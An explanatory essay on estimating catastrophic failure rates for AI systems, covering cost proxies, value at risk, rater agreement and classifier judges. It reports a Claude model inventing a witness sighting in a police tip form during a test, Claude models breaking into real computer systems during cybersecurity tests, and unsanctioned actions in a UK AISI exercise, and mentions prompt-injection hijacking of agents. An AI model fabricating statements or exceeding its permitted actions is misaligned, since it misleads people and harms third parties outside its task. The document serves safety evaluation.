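# Estimating catastrophic failure rates when the cost of failure cannot be specified

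## What a catastrophic failure rate is and why the cost is missing

A catastrophic failure rate is the frequency with which a system causes harm beyond some level of severity. Anyone deciding whether a chatbot, a software agent, a robot or a self-driving car is safe enough to release would like to know this rate. In principle, evaluators can estimate it by running the system many times and dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of runs, but they must first decide which outcomes count as catastrophes. An insurer can measure the harm from a fire by the repair bill, but for most of what an AI system does, no formula converts an outcome into an amount of harm. Evaluators therefore use a cost proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the missing amount, such as a person's rating, a classifier's score or the seconds left before two vehicles would collide.

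A small incident from 2026 shows the difficulty. On 18 July, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It was taking an automated test, set by Anthropic, in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when Anthropic alerted the police in October, they found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

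Nobody can say what that cost. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts the incident in a group of cases that "had minimal real-world impact". The police spoke of real victims and grieving families, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Both assessments can be right. A spam filter happened to catch the tip, but if a detective had read it, the harm might have included wasted days, a family's raised hopes or suspicion falling on a passer-by, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. Counting broken rules instead of harm doesn't settle the question either, because a strict count might record no failure. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying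 that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

### The quantities, with ten outcomes worked by hand

An *outcome* is what follows from one use of the system, described in as much detail as the evaluator thinks matters. For the police tip, that might mean the text alone or the text plus where it ended up. A *cost function* $C$ assigns each outcome $x$ a number $C(x)$ for how harmful it is. A *severity threshold* $\tau$ is the level of harm above which an outcome counts as a catastrophic failure. The *failure rate* is then the probability that an outcome drawn from a stated population of uses $D$ lands above the threshold:

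$$p(\tau) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,C(x) > \tau\,]$$

*Value at risk* works in the opposite direction. The evaluator fixes a share of outcomes $\alpha$, say the worst 1%, and asks what cost marks the edge of it:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{\,c : \Pr[C(x) \le c\,] \ge 1-\alpha\,\}$$

This is a quantile of the cost. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, defines it for utility as the largest utility attained with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Treating cost as negative utility and flipping the sign of the result gives the version here.

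*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the outcomes in that worst share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u \, du$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the worst share is everything, and CVaR is simply the expected harm.

An imaginary agent that fills in web forms has ten equally likely outcomes, and a scorer has ventured a number for each. The last column squares those numbers for later use.

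| Outcome | Cost | Cost squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Form completed as intended | 0 each | 0 each |
| 4–5. Typo in a search box | 1 each | 1 each |
| 6. Duplicate newsletter sign-up | 2 | 4 |
| 7. Stray comment on a forum | 3 | 9 |
| 8. Unwanted clinic appointment | 8 | 64 |
| 9. False complaint against a landlord | 20 | 400 |
| 10. False tip that a detective follows up | 65 | 4,225 |

If the threshold is 10, two of the ten outcomes cost more than that, so the failure rate is 20%. Value at risk at the 20% level is the smallest cost that at least 80% of outcomes do not exceed. Eight outcomes cost 8 or less, so it is 8. CVaR at 20% is the average of the two worst outcomes, (20 + 65) / 2 = 42.5. The expected harm is 100 / 10 = 10.

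Two details can lead to errors when calculating CVaR on real data. First, the worst share may include only part of an outcome. The worst 15% of ten outcomes is one and a half outcomes, so CVaR at 15% is (65 + 0.5 × 20) / 1.5 = 50. Second, a common shortcut, averaging every cost at or above the value at risk, goes wrong when each outcome carries a sizeable share of the probability. Here it would include the clinic appointment and give (8 + 20 + 65) / 3 = 31 instead of 42.5.

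### What only an ordering can support

The scorer made up the cost of 65 for the false tip. Suppose a second scorer ranks the outcomes in the same order but thinks the bad ones are far worse, and so squares every cost. The threshold rises from 10 to 100. Outcomes 9 and 10 are still above it and the other eight are still below, so the failure rate is still 20%. Value at risk rises from 8 to 64, but it is still the cost of the same clinic appointment.

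So a failure rate takes only an ordering of outcomes and a line drawn across it. Stretch the scale however you like, and as long as the order survives and the line moves too, the rate stays put. (Leave the line at 10 while squaring the costs and the clinic appointment crosses it, for a rate of 30%. Carrying a numerical cutoff from one scoring scheme to another is an easy way to make this mistake.)

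CVaR and expected harm depend on the magnitude of each harm, so a scorer's arbitrary choice of scale can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose a second agent matches the first except that its two worst outcomes each have a harm of 45 on the first scorer's scale. On that scale the second agent is slightly worse, because its 20% CVaR is 45 against 42.5 and its expected harm is 10.5 against 10. On the squared scale it is clearly better, with a CVaR of 2,025 against 2,312.5 and an expected harm of 412.9 against 470.4. The two agents have the same failure rate on both scales.

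People seem able to rank incidents by severity even when they cannot put a number on the harm. Anthropic judged the behaviours in its October report, including the police tip, "significantly less severe" than a set of earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search for further break-ins that found "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Both statements rank outcomes, but neither specifies how many times worse one is than another. The ranking is still open to dispute, because Anthropic ranked from the standpoint of alignment and security, and a homicide detective might rank differently.

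Automated scoring often has the same structure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) scores answers to harmful requests with a judge, a language model or trained classifier that labels outputs for harm. The judge gives each answer a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and an answer counts as harmful at 0.75 or above. If the five levels were relabeled 1, 2, 3, 10 and 500 and the cutoff stayed at the fourth level, the same answers would count as harmful, but the average score would be very different.

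This robustness discards information about how bad the worst case gets, which may be most of what a decision-maker cares about in a catastrophe. If the 65 in the table were 6,500, because the false tip had sent an innocent person to prison, the failure rate would still be 20% and value at risk would still be 8. Only measures that depend on the size of the losses would change, such as CVaR at 20%, which would rise from 42.5 to 3,260.

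The split also applies to decisions. Simeone contrasts a risk-neutral agent, which maximises average utility, with a risk-averse one, which maximises value at risk. Rescaling utilities without changing their order can change the risk-neutral agent's choice but not the risk-averse agent's, because a higher quantile stays higher. But both agents start from a utility function that someone has already written down, and even the risk-averse agent needs at least its ordering of outcomes.

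### Three ways for the number to be wrong

An estimated failure rate can be wrong because the evaluator saw too few outcomes, an error that spending more money and time on testing can reduce. If 1 output in 1,000 fails, 10,000 outputs will contain about 10 failures, give or take 3, which is an error of roughly a third. A million outputs will contain about 1,000 failures, give or take 32, which is an error of about 3%.

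More samples do not fix a proxy that mislabels. Suppose a judge catches every harmful output but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, the judge flags about 11 in every 1,000, only 1 of which is harmful. Testing a million outputs would still give a rate of about 11 in 1,000, with a narrow and misleading margin of error. Mislabelling can also hide failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three break-ins after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. While assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, Anthropic later learned that the search had missed a set of them, one of which contained a fourth break-in. Running the same search over more files of the kind it already recognised would not have helped.

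The remaining source of error is that people have not settled how to define harm. In the table, a threshold of 5 gives a failure rate of 30%, 10 gives 20% and 50 gives 10%. People have to decide whether a false complaint against a landlord is a catastrophe, and they may disagree. More testing makes the estimated rate at each threshold more precise, but it doesn't determine which threshold to use. The police tip is a worse case of the same problem because people also dispute what the outcome is. An evaluator who scores what happened sees a message in a spam folder, while one who scores what the model did sees a fabricated witness statement in a murder case.

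Of the three errors, only the one from too few observations shrinks with more testing. A large test can make the other two harder to notice, because the reported margin of error usually covers only sampling error.

### Why very small rates still matter

A rate of one failure per million queries sounds negligible. At a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is

$$n\varepsilon = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-6} = 1 \text{ per day}$$

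and the chance of at least one on a given day, if queries fail independently, is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure are different quantities, but they are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues, who estimate such small probabilities by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, confuse them in a footnote. They correctly give the average as one harmful output a day, but support it with the formula for the chance of at least one, which they set approximately equal to $n\varepsilon = 1$. That approximation is good when $n\varepsilon$ is small. For example, at 0.01 expected failures a day, the chance of at least one is 0.995%. At one expected failure a day, the approximation implies that a failure is certain every day, but about 37% of days would have no failures and about 26% would have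 two or more.

The slip doesn't weaken their argument, which is about models that people query billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, the same rate gives an expected 1,000 failures, and a day without any is virtually impossible.

Independence matters more for the 63% chance of at least one failure in a day than for the average. If failures cluster, for instance because one popular prompt sets off many at once, the long-run average stays at one a day, but more days pass without a failure. An organisation can use the expected count to estimate how many people it will harm, but if it has promised zero incidents this quarter, it needs the chance of at least one, which it can't estimate without knowing something about clustering.

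### A rate of what, and per what?

A failure rate depends on which uses are counted, and that choice can affect the rate far more than any other an evaluator makes. Three break-ins in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, so the apparent rate fell by a factor of around 2,500 even though the number of known break-ins had risen by one.

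The figure at the other extreme comes from a much narrower population. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is not directly comparable with the other two because both the population and the definition of failure differ. None of the three is a rate for ordinary customers, most of whom do not ask for help with hacking.

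The unit matters as much. If each output of a chatbot fails independently with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ outputs fails with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. A chatbot that fails on 0.01% of outputs therefore fails in 0.2% of 20-output conversations and for 9.5% of users who each receive 1,000 outputs in a year. If the failures were instead concentrated on a few users, the figure per user could be as low as 0.01%, so converting between units requires knowing how failures cluster.

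Angell and colleagues have measured something close to this. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without the trick wording people use to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered each request once, always choosing its likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, another small model, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. Part of the increase may come from the randomness, since the single answers had none, but most of it surely comes from counting a request if any of its 10,000 answers was harmful. The ranking of models also changed. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with one answer per request, but to more of them with over 1,000.

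For machines that move, the choice is often between a failure rate per mile and one per hour. Suppose a car has 1 serious failure per million miles at 60 miles an hour, and a pavement delivery robot has 5 per million miles at 4 miles an hour. The robot's failure rate is five times the car's per mile but only a third of the car's per hour, at 20 failures per million hours against 60. A city concerned with parcel deliveries would want the rate per mile or, better, per parcel, while a pedestrian sharing the pavement with the robot all afternoon would find the rate per hour more useful.

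## Getting people to rate how bad a failure is

To measure a failure rate, an evaluator has to rank outcomes by severity and set a threshold for failure, and for most AI systems both depend on people's judgment. If the evaluator only asks raters how severe an output is, one may score the text itself, another what somebody could do with it, and another what would probably happen as a result. All of these are reasonable interpretations, so the evaluator has to pick one before writing a scale.

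### Words, deeds and consequences

Rating the text alone works for harms caused by reading it, such as abuse aimed at a user. The text to rate is the system's response. Some evaluators rate the user's request instead, because requests stay the same from model to model, but a request is a poor guide to how harmful the response will be. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compares prompts and responses that people had graded on a four-level scale from safe to high. The response was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of pairs, equally harmful in 36% and more harmful in 3%. That 3% matters a lot for counting rare failures, and it includes harmless prompts that drew harmful detail nobody had requested.

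The tone of dangerous instructions hardly matters, so it makes more sense to rate the act they would assist. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (2025), a benchmark of tricks for getting past a model's refusals, rates the harm that could come from "the act the response describes or facilitates" on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 means potential harm to humanity's existence. The score reflects what a capable and determined person could do with the answer, but doesn't account for how few such people there are.

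Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, add that missing piece by multiplying:

$$\text{Expected harm} = \text{Severity} \times \Pr(\text{execution} \mid \text{response})$$

They grade severity from 1 to 5. To estimate probability, they also grade difficulty from 1 to 5, based on the expertise, equipment, time and legal risk the act would involve, and assume that harder acts are less likely. A language model assigned both grades, and people checked a sample of the difficulty grades.

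Harmful requests in two large collections of real conversations had average difficulty grades of 1.35 and 1.13, so most such requests from real users are easy to carry out. The average grade in four standard test sets was about 1.47 times as high.

A careful evaluator might trust the multiplication less, because the main text gives no rule for turning a difficulty grade into a probability.

A deed of severity 5 and difficulty 3 can rank above or below one of severity 2 and difficulty 1, depending on the rule for converting difficulty to probability. If the probability falls in even steps, from 1 at difficulty 1 to 0.2 at difficulty 5, the severe deed scores 5 × 0.6 = 3 and the milder one scores 2 × 1 = 2. If the probability halves at each step, the severe deed scores 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and the milder one still scores 2. Multiplying severity by probability also treats severity 5 as exactly five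 times as bad as severity 1, which is hard to believe of a scale that runs from low harm to catastrophe.

Rating answers by expected harm can also leave catastrophes out of the count. Suppose each of 1,000 answers has a 1% chance of leading to a harm of severity 5, so that ten such harms follow on average. Each answer's expected harm is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so if the threshold for a failure is 4, the evaluator records none. It is safer to record severity and likelihood separately, apply the threshold to severity, and count each of these answers as one hundredth of a catastrophe.

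### Scales and clinical classes

The simplest instrument is an ordinal scale, a set of ordered levels such as mild, moderate and severe. It is quick to use, and an evaluator can set the severity threshold at one of the levels. But raters may interpret the levels differently. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem about Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, because it doesn't formally define "severe harm". The reviewers would have expected a medical safety case to specify patient outcomes, or a car maker's to use an injury scale. A related Google DeepMind paper defines severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Leaving that decision to society is defensible, but a rater can't use the definition to judge a particular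 output.

A single scale can also force raters to trade off unlike harms in their heads. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how chatbots treat disabled people, asked raters to grade severity separately by how urgently someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Separate grades can distinguish dangerous physical advice, which may have no legal consequences, from helping to deny someone a vote, which may put nobody in immediate danger. Someone still has to decide which combinations of grades count as catastrophic.

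Medicine has a ready-made alternative. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts harm to patients into five classes:

| Class | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|
| None | No symptoms and no treatment needed |
| Mild | Symptoms with little or short-lived loss of function, needing at most minor treatment or observation |
| Moderate | A need for further procedures or treatment, a longer stay, or lasting harm |
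| Severe | A need for life-saving or other major intervention, shortened life expectancy, or major lasting harm |
| Death | On the balance of probabilities, the incident caused death or brought it forward in the short term |

These classes refer to things a clinician could look up in a patient's record, so raters have less room to apply their own standards. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used the classes to grade 259 bad suggestions that an inexperienced doctor might make, then measured how often language models repeated those suggestions. The classes fit medical advice well and could also work for injuries caused by robots, but they fit other harms badly. For example, the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably rank as "none".

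### Best-worst scaling, from choices to costs

When harms differ in kind, people often find it easier to compare them than to grade each one. In *best-worst scaling*, a rater sees a few items, usually four, and picks the most and the least harmful. With four items, those two choices give the order of every pair except the two items in the middle, or five of the six pairs.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to rate how bad wrong answers to 15,000 questions would be. Four invented errors illustrate the calculation. Each is a wrong answer that somebody relies on: a child's dose of a painkiller, the deadline for a legal appeal, the roasting time for a chicken, and a quiz question. Ten raters each pick the worst error and the least bad. Four pick the dose as worst and the quiz as least bad. In the same order, two pick the deadline and the quiz, two the dose and the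 chicken, one the chicken and the quiz, and one the dose and the deadline.

The next step is to turn the choices into scores. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each item $i$ a score $\eta_i$ and assumes that the chance of a rater judging $i$ worse than $j$ is

$$\Pr(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{e^{\eta_i}+e^{\eta_j}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores under which each item's expected number of wins equals the number it really had. The dose, for example, beats the deadline 7 times out of 9, the chicken 7 out of 8 and the quiz 10 out of 10, for 24 wins in 27 comparisons. (Lei and colleagues fit a close relative of this model, in which the judge picks the worst of the four and then the least bad of the remaining three.)

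Finally, Lei and colleagues convert each score to a cost:

$$L_i = 2\exp(\eta_i - \text{median } \eta)$$

For the four errors the results are:

| Wrong answer | Named worst | Named least bad | Comparisons won | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's dose | 7 | 0 | 24 of 27 | 1.73 | 11.3 |
| Appeal deadline | 2 | 1 | 13 of 23 | 0.36 | 2.9 |
| Roasting time | 1 | 2 | 10 of 23 | −0.36 | 1.4 |
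| Quiz question | 0 | 7 | 3 of 27 | −1.73 | 0.35 |

Lei and colleagues chose the 2 in the formula to make the median error twice as bad as a correct answer is good. They took this ratio from experiments in which people weighed losses of money about twice as heavily as gains. On the full set of questions, the costs range from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

The ratios between those costs come from how consistently raters chose, so the costs are not the magnitudes of harm that a measure such as CVaR needs. The model gives the dose 3.9 times the cost of the deadline because it puts the odds of a rater judging the dose worse at 3.9 to 1. If all ten raters had named the dose as worst, it would have won every comparison and its best-fitting score would have been infinite. The same would happen if everyone agreed that losing £101 is worse than losing £100, even though it is only slightly worse.

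The judges in UtilityBench were also language models, at least two for each group of four questions and more where they disagreed. To check the models' judgments, Lei and colleagues had 25 master's and doctoral students make the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions, with three students seeing each group. The Spearman correlation between the human and model rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71. Lei and colleagues then shuffled the models' scores within each type of question 9,999 times, and no shuffle matched the human ranking as well as the real scores did, so the agreement reflects more than a shared view that, say, medical questions matter more than trivia. These results are decent support for the order, but they don't test whether the worst error is really some 1,500 times as bad as the mildest.

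Best-worst scaling works well when an evaluator needs a fine ranking of varied harms, or when raters use number scales differently. It doesn't provide a severity threshold, because raters must pick a worst outcome from each set even if all four are trivial errors. An evaluator can add a threshold by including a few outcomes that people have already agreed lie at it and using their scores as the cutoff.

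### How often raters agree

Two raters can agree a great deal by luck. If each calls 90% of outputs harmless at random, they will agree on 82% of them without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

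The correction for chance agreement can be large. Two clinicians independently graded 114 of the suggestions in the study by Lopez and colleagues and chose the same WHO class for 78.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.716. In DisaBench, pairs of raters labelled 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe and agreed on 72.8%, but kappa averaged only 0.31. Chance alone would produce about 23% agreement with the clinicians' mix of five classes, compared with about 61% with DisaBench's two labels, one of which the raters used for roughly a quarter of responses.

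Kappa counts a disagreement between "mild" and "moderate" the same as one between "mild" and "death". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. For the clinicians it is 0.805 or 0.881, depending on the amount of credit, so most of their disagreements must have been between neighbouring classes.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a report on how its chatbot responds to people in distress, gives only raw agreement between raters. More than 170 mental health experts helped, and they reviewed over 1,800 answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Whether that is good depends on how often they approved of an answer. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.48 if each clinician approved half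 the answers, but only 0.19 if each approved 80%.

The same report estimates how many people such answers reach. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards* gives the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent as 0.15%, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, and the share showing possible signs of psychosis or mania as 0.07%, or about 560,000. These are rates of distress among users, not failure rates. The Decoder reports that 91% of the updated model's answers on suicide complied with OpenAI's guidelines, but applying the remaining 9% to the 1.2 million users, which would give 108,000 people a week, mixes two different populations. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* notes that OpenAI tested with high-risk prompts, not only with real-world data.

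### A shared order and different lines

DisaBench shows that raters tend to agree on which kinds of harm are worse but not on how high to score them. Its four raters, who had personal experience of disability, scored 175 prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. They ranked the twelve categories of harm almost identically (correlation 0.99), but one rater's median score was 2 and another's was 4. If scores of 4 or more counted as harmful, the stricter rater would count at least half the prompts as harmful, and the more lenient one would count fewer than half, perhaps far fewer.

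The 0.99 slightly overstates the raters' agreement, because averaging over a category hides disagreements about single prompts. On individual prompts, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.632 for harmfulness and between 0.43 and 0.56 for the three severity grades. Even so, the raters agreed far more about which kinds of harm are worse than about how high to score them, and a failure rate depends on both.

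In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) examined where on a harm scale people disagree most. A hundred people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about Seattle's weather as an example of 0 and a question about trafficking children as an example of 100. Ratings varied most for prompts written to be of intermediate to high harm, from about 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1. This is partly because the examples fixed the two ends of the scale and left people to work out the middle for themselves. The study has too few severe prompts to tell whether people agree again about the very worst cases, where a threshold for catastrophe would lie. Its design called for only about 3% of the prompts, four or five, to be at the top two levels of harm.

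### Turning grades into weights

Many evaluators want one number for a system, so they give each severity grade a weight and add up the weights of its failures, though few have a good reason for the weights they use.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a test of bias in language models, weights severe, moderate and mild harm 3:2:1. It assigns the weights by field of use, not by individual outcome. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health get a 3, education, recommendation and translation get a 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get a 1. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the categories involve subjective judgment and that users can adjust the weights. The field of use is also only a rough guide to harm. General chatbots get the lowest weight, yet OpenAI estimates that over a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent while talking to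 one.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) weight mild, moderate and severe medical errors 1:8:24 in *First, do NOHARM*. These weights came from a search for a stable ranking of AI systems, not from a judgment of how much worse a severe error is. For each set of weights, they ranked the systems, changed the weights slightly and used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how much the ranking changed. They chose the lowest weights for which the correlation reached 0.95.

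A leaderboard's stability, though desirable, is not evidence that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. If severe errors counted a million times as much as any others, they would almost entirely determine the ranking, and small changes to the weights would barely affect it. One severe error equals 3 mild ones under the HALF ratio and 24 under the NOHARM ratio, so the choice of ratio can determine which of two systems looks safer.

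The agreement figure in NOHARM needs similar care. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible medical actions on a nine-point scale, and Wu and colleagues report 95.5% concordance on the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. They count ratings as concordant if they span no more than three neighbouring points, such as 7, 8 and 9. All three of these ratings mean that the doctor should take the action, but skipping it would be a mild error at 7, a moderate one at 8 and a severe one at 9. Ratings can therefore count as concordant even if they range from mild to severe. Concordance was 84% under a stricter definition, which required the ratings to be identical or to have one physician a point away from the other two.

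### Is disagreement noise?

One view is that raters disagree because somebody made a mistake. People skim, misread, get tired and use scales differently, and if these are the only causes of disagreement, averaging over more raters brings the evaluator closer to the right answer. The rival view is that people who read the same output with equal care can still disagree because they value different things.

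DisaBench gives the rival view some support. Raters agreed least about responses that pity or glorify disabled people (kappa = 0.09) and more about physical harm. The categories each rater scored highest also matched that rater's own experience of disability. Someone who finds pity demeaning hasn't misread the response. But the match between scores and experience could reflect either expertise or partiality, and the data don't show which.

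Li and colleagues argue that disagreement among raters is signal rather than noise. They found that people who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much raters' traits could explain. Much of the variation remains unexplained and could come from carelessness or from personal values that no questionnaire captured. Asking the same people to rate some items again a few weeks later would help to separate the two, since ratings based on values should change less than careless ones.

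The dispute matters because evaluators have to combine the ratings, and how they do so can change the failure rate more than most changes to the system would. In DisaBench, two people labelled each response. They agreed on 382 responses, calling 67 of them harmful, and disagreed on the other 143. A fifth rater then judged the disputed responses and found 57 of them harmful. Kim and colleagues report the rates of 17.5% and 23.6% below, and the other rates are calculated from their counts.

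| How to treat the two labels | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful only if both raters say so | 12.8% |
| Leave out disputed responses | 17.5% |
| Let a fifth rater settle disputes | 23.6% |
| Average the labels | 26.4% |
| Harmful if either rater says so | 40.0% |

Leaving out the disputed responses lowers the rate, because the fifth rater found 40% of them harmful, compared with 17.5% of the agreed ones. Settling the disputes is better, although here the final rate could have been anywhere between 12.8% and 40%, depending on one person's standard.

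The *mean* uses every rating and becomes steadier as raters are added, but it can match nobody's opinion. If two people rate an output 0 and two rate it 100, the mean is 50, the same as if all four had rated it 50. A *majority* vote is little affected by one careless or eccentric rater and needs only a yes or no from each person. But if an output harms a group that makes up a quarter of the panel, the other raters can outvote the people who would recognise the harm.

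*Worst-case* aggregation, which counts an output as a failure if any rater does, protects that minority and suits cases where a missed catastrophe does far more harm than a false alarm. But the measured failure rate rises with the number of raters. If each rater wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently of the others, a panel of three will flag about 3% of them, a panel of ten about 10% and a panel of a hundred about 63%. Some methods fall between the mean and the worst case. *SHARP* (2026), for example, combines the scores of automated judges with a formula called log-sum-exp, which gives higher scores more influence.

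Medical researchers have handled disagreement between raters in opposite ways. When two clinicians disagreed, Lopez and colleagues kept the more severe label. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three physicians did, and otherwise moved it down a class, because they considered severe ratings especially noisy.

Suppose the noise view is right and 2% of outcomes are truly severe. Three raters work independently, and each recognises a severe outcome 80% of the time and mistakes another outcome for a severe one 10% of the time. The estimated rate of severe outcomes is then 1.1% if all three raters must agree, 4.5% by majority vote, and 28.5% if a single vote is enough. Unanimity comes closest to the true 2%, but it misses about half of the truly severe outcomes, so it would be a poor way to find the cases that need fixing. When harms are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber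 real cases, so an evaluator has to estimate the raters' error rates and correct for them.

If people disagree because of their values, there is no single true failure rate to recover. Adding raters then gives a more precise picture of how opinion divides, and an accurate report gives a range of failure rates, one for each group or standard. Most panels probably contain both kinds of disagreement, which is a strong reason not to reduce the ratings to one label too early.

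### A protocol for collecting ratings

An evaluator starting from scratch could proceed like this:

1. Write down whether raters are to judge the words, the deed or the consequence. If likelihood matters, ask for it separately from severity.
2. Give two or three example outcomes for every level of the scale, and put the most effort into the levels on either side of the severity threshold. For a software agent, use facts that raters can check in a log, such as whether anyone could undo the action and whether it affected people outside the task.
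3. Have at least three people rate each item without seeing each other's answers. Include people whom the harm would affect, and keep the size of the panel fixed across the systems under comparison.
4. Add raters where the result is close to the threshold. If individual ratings on a 100-point scale typically differ from the average by 20 points, the mean of three raters has a standard error of about 12 points, and the mean of twelve has one of about 6. That matters for an item averaging 65 when the threshold is 60, and hardly at all for one averaging 10. Set the rule for adding raters in advance and apply it on both sides of the line, because rechecking only the apparent failures would push the rate down.
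5. Ask each rater to repeat a small share of the items after a few weeks, to see how much of the disagreement is inconsistency.
6. Report kappa, or its weighted form for an ordered scale, alongside raw agreement and the share of items that received each label.
7. Keep every raw rating with an anonymous code for the rater, along with any written reasons. Compute the failure rate under at least the majority and worst-case rules. If someone later moves the threshold or objects to the weights, the evaluator can recalculate without having to recruit the panel again.

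## Using a classifier as a stand-in for human judgment

A panel of people might rate a few thousand outputs in a month, but estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes millions of rated outputs. Evaluators therefore usually use a classifier to label most of the outputs and ask people to check a sample of its labels, so the classifier's errors affect the estimated failure rate.

### From output to score to label

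Developers can train a judge on human labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators grade 1,275 difficult requests on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful, then collapsed the scale to two labels and trained classifiers on them. Even with two labels, kappa between annotators was only 0.55, so the classifiers learned from labels that people often dispute. These classifiers screen users' requests, but a developer can build a judge of outputs the same way by having people label outputs.

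The best of these classifiers, a small open model, had an average F1 of 0.836 on five public test sets, compared with 0.815 for GPT-5.4 given only instructions. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged items that are harmful, with *sensitivity*, the share of harmful items that are flagged.

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the classifier if it is given a rubric. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots acting as mental health counsellors and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge's prompt contains the conversation, a definition and example of one kind of harm, and a five-level severity scale written for that kind. The model returns a level with its reasons. The paper counts level 2 and above as a clinically significant failure, although the label for level 2 is "Minimal Concern". Someone interested in catastrophes would want a much higher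 cut-off, and could apply one to the stored levels without running the judge again.

Other judges return a continuous score. One version of the StrongREJECT judge gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, and evaluators often treat anything above 0.5 as harmful. A score can also come from a language model's word probabilities. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies ways to spot an agent that has obeyed instructions an attacker planted in, say, an email. In one method, a language model checks whether each step pursues a goal the user didn't set, and the step's score is the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when it gives its conclusion. The highest step score is the score for the whole session.

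Scoring a session by its highest-scoring step makes long sessions look worse. If the judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independently of the others, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-step sessions.

A cut-off turns the score into a label. Abbasi and colleagues set the cut-off for the detectors they trained at the 20th percentile of the scores of known attacks, so that 80% of those attacks score above it. This fixes the sensitivity, at least on the training data, but leaves the number of false flags uncontrolled. For rare failures, it often makes more sense to choose a tolerable number of false flags first, set the cut-off to match using harmless outputs, and then measure how many harmful outputs score above it.

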